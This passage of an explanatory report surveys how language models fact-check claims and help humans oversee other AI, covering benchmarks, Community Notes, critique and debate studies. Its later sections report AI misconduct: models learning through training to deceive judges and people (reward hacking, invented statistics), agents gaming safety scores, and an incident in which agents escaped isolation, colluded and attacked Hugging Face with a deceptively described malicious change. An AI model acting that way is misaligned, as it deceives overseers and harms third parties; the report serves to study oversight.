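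If that sample was typical, SAFE was right on at most 93% of the facts and the annotators on at most 79%. The true figures could be lower, because SAFE and the annotators may sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer. The paper called SAFE's performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, replied that this might mean only that SAFE beat an underpaid crowd worker, and said it was like calling 1985 chess software superhuman. His objection is fair, because the study didn't compare SAFE with professional fact-checkers. But a company that would otherwise have hired crowd workers could reasonably prefer SAFE.

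### Checking a claim against a document

A tester can isolate the fourth step by giving the model the evidence and asking whether the evidence supports the claim. This doesn't test whether the claim is true. If Eastmere's minutes recorded the wrong sum, a perfect checker would still approve a claim that repeated it.

Even this narrower task isn't solved. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims that people have checked against source documents. Systems are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing scores 50%. In November 2026 the best systems scored about 79.5%. One of them was Hobbs and Hinson's own commercial product, which was statistically tied with the best published rival.

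Two of the fast models inside that product accepted about 89% of supported claims when used alone, but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. If 100 claims in a batch of 1,000 were unsupported, such a model would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 99 supported ones. Only about two in five flags would be correct, and 33 unsupported claims would get through.

Some of the remaining mistakes may be in the reference labels. All the leading systems scored about 60% on one of the benchmark's eleven datasets, although they differed more on others. The claim that reviewers improve along with models in general also doesn't hold for every skill. Hobbs and Hinson cite the company Vectara's leaderboard, on which models summarise a document they are given. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, released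 in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

### When somebody has already checked the claim

To check a claim against the world, a model needs to know the relevant facts or find them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American website PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say they didn't have enough information. They were scored by macro-F1, averaged over the six ratings. Random guessing would score at most about 0.17.

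| Help the model had | Effect on macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | Scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | Gains averaged 0.06, and one model lost 0.03 |
| Web search, GPT-4o | Gained 0.50 |
| Web search, GPT-4o mini | Gained 0.35 |
| Web search, two Gemini models | Scored lower than without search |
| Summaries of PolitiFact's articles | Scores of up to 0.90 |

The scores without help understate how well models can tell true claims from false ones, because the models also had to match PolitiFact's exact rating. PolitiFact rated as "False" a claim that all McDonald's fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, and as "Pants on Fire" a claim that a video showed Elon Musk calling Oreos satanic. A model that swapped these ratings would be marked wrong both times, despite correctly identifying both claims as untrue. In an older study that DeVerna and colleagues cite,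 GPT-3 was right about nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false.

Search raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.77, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim, so in many cases it had found the answer rather than worked it out. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, which probably explains why search didn't help them.

The summaries revealed even more, because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The system chose the six summaries most similar to the claim, and the right one was among them 98% of the time. A model could therefore score very well by copying the verdict from the matching summary. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to information and not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't establish this, since the models never had to reach a verdict from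 the evidence themselves. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have tested this better.

The result is still useful to a platform, because false stories come back year after year, and a model that can match a new post to an old fact-check could apply one person's work to thousands of copies. The platform would need to choose its sources carefully. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* notes that nearly 99% of the sources cited by the GPT models were credible, according to the rating company NewsGuard, but that the sources leaned left overall. Conservative users might therefore distrust the verdicts, even if they were accurate.

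All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may search better, but they would still find no match for a claim that nobody had checked.

### When nobody has checked it yet

In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began testing whether language models can tell true claims from false ones. Its reporters put a neutral question about a claim to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing an article on it, and again once the article was online. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors.

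Most of the errors concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model described an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. ChatGPT misidentified a clip from a video game as footage of Israel's missile defences. It also identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as a burning building in Tel Aviv, and supplied a street name, a date and the Israeli news outlet that had supposedly posted it first, details that a reader might well have taken as a sign of careful research.

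Full Fact's articles often led models to correct their answers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer after publication. But two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Claims worth fact-checking are also harder than average. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the programming interface (API), through which developers connect their own software to a model, instead of the consumer version of ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that when it retested the same claims on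 its website, the answers consistently debunked them. The fact-check articles were probably online by then, so the retest may have been easier. OpenAI's point about links is stronger, since a model that couldn't open a post would have been describing a picture it had no access to, though its answer should have made that clear.

Grok had similar trouble a year earlier. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes it giving opposite verdicts on the same war footage, sometimes within a minute. Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University, interviewed in Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026), thinks AI can be very helpful against well-debunked conspiracy theories and often-repeated myths. He suggests it pass breaking news and anything else it can't easily verify to human fact-checkers.

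### Guessing when the answer is unknown

That arrangement works only if a model can tell when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of questions it answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

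The rate varies widely among the leading models. In late 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Astra's rate is high because it tends to answer when it should decline, not because it knows little. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, for the share of questions it gets right.

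Suppose a fact-checking platform must choose between two models, and people will handle any questions the model leaves unanswered. The first model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, so 236 of its 836 answers (28%) are wrong. The second knows only 500 answers but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so 20 of its 520 answers (about 4%) are wrong. The platform should choose the second model, even though it knows less, because a much smaller share of its answers are wrong.

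The test asks about general facts, not rumours or photographs, so a low rate on it doesn't guarantee that a model will be cautious during a war. But guessing already causes trouble where people could have looked up the answer. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving invented or suspect AI content by November 2026.

### How often chatbots agree with fact-checkers

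Users of the social network X can tag Grok or another AI system, Perplexity, under a post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. The two systems agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one was wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a preprint from the fact-checking company Lenz, likewise warns that the verdict can depend on which leading model people ask.

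The researchers also had human fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Grok's agreement rate was therefore 85% of the human rate, and Perplexity's was 90%. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the version that replies on X did, and *@Grok Is This True?* found no significant difference between the API versions' agreement with the fact-checkers and the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

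This is the best evidence that a model can match professionals, but 100 posts is a small sample. A simple percentage based on it has a margin of error of about ten points, so the study could have missed a real gap. Agreement is also a poor guide to which mistakes a system makes. Glauser reports that, in the same research, the two systems rated between 21% and 28% of the posts that X's users had judged misleading as true.

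A score for one version of a model may not apply to another, even when both have the same name. In the dispute over Full Fact's tests, OpenAI suggested that testing through an API might make its product look worse than it is, but Grok's API versions got better results than the product people were using.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, strongly advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story, though it says Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts. It has also found users' requests to Grok useful, because a post that many people ask Grok to verify is probably worth a fact-checker's attention, whatever Grok replies.

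### A model that writes Community Notes

X mostly leaves corrections to its users, who propose short Community Notes and rate each other's. AI programs can now propose notes too. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such program for three months from November 2025, on posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading.

Their program carried out most of the five steps described above. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It wrote none for 29.0% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and none for another 6.9% because there wasn't enough evidence. It based the notes it did write on what Grok had found, and software checked each note's links, its length and whether its wording was too opinionated.

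Li and Bakker compared the program's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, politically neutral raters scored the model's notes about 0.10 higher. The gap was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The model's lead was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. When people rated both a model's note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time.

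A helpfulness rating isn't an accuracy score. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains how X's main scoring model predicts the rating that a user will give to a note:

predicted rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and i_user is how generously this user tends to rate. The two f terms place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice is close to left and right. If conservatives like a note because it suits their views, the product f_user × f_note accounts for their approval. The note's helpfulness score, i_note, is what remains. To appear publicly, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and must not be too far to either side of the viewpoint scale.

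The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, so a false note that convinces both sides will score well, and an accurate note that one side rejects will score badly. Raters can still be good judges of accuracy. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, but that result doesn't show how well raters judge an unfamiliar video from a war.

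The score also depends on the number of ratings, k. It works out as

i_note = r × k ÷ (k + 9),

where r is the average of what is left of the ratings after the other terms. The typical note from the model had 22 ratings, so it needed an r of 0.56 to reach 0.40. The typical human note had 51 and needed only 0.47. Human notes had more ratings mainly because people could write at once, while the program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. This helps explain why X displayed 18.0% of the human notes but only 13.1% of the model's, even though raters liked the model's notes more. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes came out slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.18.

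The closest thing to a measure of accuracy is an "incorrect" tag that raters could choose when they rated a note as less than fully helpful. They chose it 24.0% of the time for the model's notes and 22.6% for the human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. So the model's notes won on other grounds, with raters more often praising their sources and less often complaining of bias. But raters also said more often that the model's notes weren't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally, as in the second step of the Eastmere example.

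In this system people make the final decision, which usually stops bad notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one note that users voted not to display, which stated that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. But a draft can do harm before anyone votes. In October 2025 another AI program proposed a note wrongly saying that a new video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

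Chatbots may also discourage people from writing Community Notes on X. Indicator describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected what would have happened to the notes if Grok had never been available on X. In the three months after it became available, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else may have caused part of the drop. If chatbots caused it, they are reducing the supply of human fact-checks they depend on.

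### What readers come to believe

A fact-check is useful only if its readers end up believing more true things or fewer false ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks by people, some saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and a control group saw none. The study measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones they believed.

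Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's didn't raise it, although ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. It confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, labelled four false and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT labelled them false. Belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it gave an uncertain answer, perhaps because readers took that as a sign that the story could be true.

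That last result complicates the case for having models admit what they don't know. An "I can't tell" helps a moderator, who can investigate further, but it may mislead someone scrolling past a headline. A platform could avoid the problem by sending such cases to human reviewers and showing readers nothing until the reviewers had an answer. But the finding comes from only two headlines, so it may not apply to others.

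ChatGPT's failure probably had more to do with its own inaccuracy than with AI fact-checks in general. Human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT had confirmed hardly any of those. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checks by newer language models made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

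Knowing that a fact-check came from Grok made Republican and Democratic participants respond to it differently, but knowing that it came from Perplexity had no such effect. People on X always know which of the two they have asked. Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and the reverse is true of Perplexity.

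## Whether model critiques help people judge work they cannot check alone

A model's critique can help people find flaws they would otherwise miss, and a debate between two models can help people choose the right answer when the debaters show them evidence. The benefit is smaller when there is no hidden evidence to reveal, and some kinds of help make practised reviewers less accurate. Researchers have measured these effects on stories, short programs and factual claims, where they already knew the right answers, but the alignment research that Leike wants people to supervise often has no known answer.

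### Critique and debate

If the people who rate a model's programs during training can't see a flaw, the model may learn to write programs that only look right. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this the problem of scalable oversight.

One remedy is critique, where a model lists an answer's flaws and a person decides which are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user wants a function that opens files only from a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, writes that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name, such as /safedir2. Many programmers wouldn't think of this, but they could confirm it in seconds after reading the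 critique.

The other remedy is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question. Each writes an argument and replies to its opponent's, usually for three rounds. A judge who knows less than they do then picks an answer. Training would reward each debater for winning, which should encourage it to expose the other's mistakes. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, the debater with the right answer should usually win, even if the judge couldn't have found the flaw in the wrong answer alone.

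### How researchers test these methods

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge's verdict, so they choose questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage. In the most common test, the debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge has not read. The judge sees a question about the story, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments. Other tests limit the judge's time, or use a non-expert or a weaker model as the judge.

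*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early success. People who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot did much better than either the chatbot alone or the same people without it.

Debate studies usually compare debate with a judge who gets no help and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy imitates the situation of a person who hears only from the AI system being judged, but it is a weak baseline because the model has to defend the wrong answer so often.

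### Early results, 2022 to 2024

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list the flaws in short summaries. Some reviewers worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from a model. For example, one summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and a critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Reviewers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

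Those reviewers might have been accepting whatever the model suggested. To check, the researchers had people write summaries and hide a flaw in each. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them, which is still less than half. The writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, against 73% for the unassisted reviewers, so the critiques hadn't led reviewers to make many more false complaints.

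McAleese and colleagues then applied model critiques to computer code. To train CriticGPT, contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They were supposed to use only bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, and training rewarded the kinds they preferred.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more false ones, so an operator who wanted fewer false reports had to accept more missed bugs.

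Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. But their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They deleted its comments more often than they added new ones, so their main contribution was to remove mistakes.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a different contractor rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, the ratings were similarly low only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but it suggests that people had missed many serious faults.

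The main early evidence for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges chose between answers to questions about stories they hadn't read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
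|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the story get about 89% of such questions right, so debate made up for nearly all of the missing information. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and choosing the most convincing. Model judges then became more accurate in debates, where an opponent could reply, but less accurate in consultancy, where nobody could.

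The genuine quotations were essential. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on nine tasks, using only models as judges. Where the debaters had a text that the judge hadn't seen, debate generally helped, but giving the judge the text helped more. On questions about mathematics, logic and science, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Much of debate's early success therefore came from giving the judge missing information, and less of it from helping the judge reason.

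Another advantage of debate was that judges caught many more of an adviser's wrong answers when it faced an opponent, though they also rejected more of its right ones. When a single adviser chose its own answer, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong.

### Recent studies with people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether people could improve on an AI fact-checker that was already more accurate than they were. People and the AI judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people 80.6%.

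But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested different kinds of help on the 280 difficult sentences. Individuals working alone got 69.3% right. Only a list of search results and quotations, without the AI's opinion, clearly improved on this, raising accuracy to 73.3%. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict got 86% right when the AI was right, against 71.3% without help, but they did worse than people without help when it was wrong. This is the automation bias described earlier, and it left them with no significant gain overall. Showing people arguments for both verdicts, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor misled them, perhaps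 because they ignored the arguments.

When several people judged each difficult sentence with the quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many participants had done the task before. In a later round, individuals working alone got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped these practised reviewers, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than no help. An operator who tested this version only when the reviewers were beginners wouldn't have noticed that it later made them less accurate.

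The most recent study of debate, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and didn't give people a text to consult. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. One debate was over whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

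Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is real, but its final accuracy is not much better than tossing a coin. With only about 90 people in that group, the difference from 50% could be due to chance, as could the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped the judges and gave confident votes more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

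The difference between 88% in 2024 and 57.6% in 2026 suggests that genuine quotations contributed a lot to the earlier result. It doesn't show that debate works less well with stronger models, because the two tests differed in too many ways. Claims about obscure technology are closer to what a supervisor of advanced AI would face, since the supervisor may not be able to confirm what either side says.

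### When the judge is also a model

Having people judge every debate would be slow and expensive, so some researchers hope to use weaker models as judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised solutions, and the weaker one judged them. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

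In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection without checking it. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, an operator could test whether it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge checks its claims.

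A debate may also be too hard for a weak judge to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judge scored 6.3 points higher with this method than with debate, but stronger judges scored about three points lower.

### Training with a critic

These studies used debate and critique to judge finished answers, but debate was originally meant for training, where the model has many chances to learn what its judge will accept.

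In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged its solutions without knowing the correct answers. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the judge also saw a critic's objections, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

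The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, on a task with no answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a critic may need more than that to explain a complicated flaw. They think critics will probably learn to fool the judge in this kind of training unless developers take such precautions. The experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether a trained critic would help or mislead people.

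### Training that makes errors persuasive

People can be fooled in a similar way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after training that rewarded answers people were likely to approve. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers:

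| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers spent the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent and included invented statistics or selective quotations that reviewers found convincing. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewers wrote.

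Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the reward was the problem. The models were small and are now old, and the reward for programs only approximated human approval. It used two simple tests because reviewers tend to write tests like that. Reviewers with more time might also have caught more errors.

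*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, found a similar pattern. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test about a marketplace, the training also led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims, and true but misleading statements.

This could affect critics too, because CriticGPT also learned from human preferences. A critic rewarded for impressing its readers could learn to invent convincing bugs. OpenAI's planted bugs give some protection, because the people ranking the critiques know at least one real flaw that a good critique should mention. The planted bugs give less protection against a false complaint elsewhere in the same critique.

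A critic's good record can make people more likely to accept its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that model advisers that had been helpful earlier persuaded people more often, while human advisers gained no such advantage. A reviewer who has seen a critic find 20 obvious bugs may therefore be too ready to believe its criticism of a program that neither of them understands.

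### When to ignore a critic

Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject 1,000 programs, of which 100 contain a serious bug. Working alone, the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. A critic reports a bug in 80% of the faulty programs and in 20% of the sound ones. That makes 260 reports, of which 80 are right and 180 are wrong.

If the reviewer checks the complaints, suppose that he or she recognises 90% of the real bugs the critic points out, and judges the remaining programs as before. The result depends on how many false complaints the reviewer believes:

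| What the reviewer does | Faulty programs approved | Sound programs rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the critic | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Follows the critic every time | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Checks complaints, believes 10% of the false ones | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Checks complaints, believes 30% of the false ones | 16 | 90 | 106 |

Accepting everything the critic flags more than doubles the reviewer's mistakes, even though the critic catches more bugs than the reviewer does. Checking each flag first reduces mistakes only if the reviewer accepts fewer than about 18% of the false alarms. A reviewer who accepts more than that would make fewer mistakes by ignoring the critic.

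This counts both kinds of mistake equally. If approving a faulty program is five times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the critic is worth using, because ignoring it leads to 245 penalty points and checking its complaints leads to 170, even if the reviewer believes 30% of the false ones.

The share of programs that are faulty matters too. If half were faulty, following the critic blindly would cause 200 mistakes, compared with 225 from ignoring it. An experiment on such a balanced set could lead an operator to trust a critic that would do harm in ordinary use. The operator needs to give reviewers some programs known to be sound and measure how often they believe the critic's false complaints.

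### Models that do safety research

When models do safety research, people have to judge work that may be beyond their ability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives more detail about the experiment described earlier, in which AI agents outperformed 28 human researchers.

Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model with it for about 30 minutes on a single chip. It then looked at the model's scores on safety tests and tried to improve them, repeating this many times. The human researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to develop one idea. Guidance from experienced researchers didn't improve the agents' results.

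With a good automatic score, people can choose the best of 150 methods without understanding why any of them works. But they still have to decide whether the score measures the right thing, and to catch agents that game it, as some agents did in the earlier experiment with a weaker teacher.

Other safety research has no score. Bowkis and colleagues describe a programme in which each generation of agents helps people work out how to align the next. It ends with an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. A developer has only a few generations of models to check such estimates against, whereas researchers can check a weather forecaster's probabilities against hundreds of days of weather. A scheming model would also try to look honest. Like Clymer's method, the programme fails if the first agents are already scheming.

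Critiques could help people judge such an estimate if its flaws, like the one in the /safedir program, are hard to notice but easy to confirm. Wentworth expects that people wouldn't recognise the fatal flaws even if a critic described them. The experiments on stories, code and facts can't settle this disagreement, because none involved judging safety research. Researchers could test it more directly by having experts plant flaws in a safety assessment, as the writers did in the summaries, and measuring whether other experts find more of them with a model's help.

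## Whether models can review the records of other AI systems

Given one transcript and a clear definition of cheating, a language model can usually tell whether the agent cheated. Models are much less reliable at working out what hundreds of agents did and why. Researchers who investigated a serious incident in August 2026 had so much to read that they relied on models anyway, and they expect that the models made mistakes nobody has caught.

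### Three researchers and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills found a way to message one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe how they studied the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

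Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These analysis agents often divided the work among sub-agents, which could have sub-agents of their own. The work used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and at three minutes a page, one person would need more than 50 hours to read just those pages.

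Much of the work consisted of twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn people about the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers checked some of the original passages, but for three of the searches they didn't have time to read much of the analysis.

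Readers of the published report can check even less, because OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The researchers paraphrased other passages, and they say the report notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the mistakes were simple. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.

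GPT-5.6 Sol also often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which was a less obvious problem. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent reported this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to look again, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. Partly because of this tendency, Albergotti concludes that AI can't yet be trusted to monitor AI.

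Wijk and colleagues also had no protection against an analysis agent that lied to them. GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice in this respect, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. One of their more reassuring findings, that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, came largely from GPT-5.6 Sol's own searches.

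They think a competent human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes and written more useful reports. But they didn't have that time, and they say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible". Without AI, they could realistically have read only a small sample of the transcripts, and they might have missed how the agents' projects fitted together.

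### Which results the researchers could check

Some of the analysis agents' work was much easier to check than the rest:

| Task | How the researchers checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find who wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages | Looked for the exact action that produced the message | Found the action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more |
| Estimate when each action happened | Compared 20 times with OpenAI's records | Times read directly from transcripts were right to within seconds, and estimates to within minutes |
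| Find agents that considered alerting people | Examined the ten cases reported | Three to six were real |
| Search all the transcripts for anything interesting | Examined the claims | Many were wrong, but some led to real conflicts between agents |

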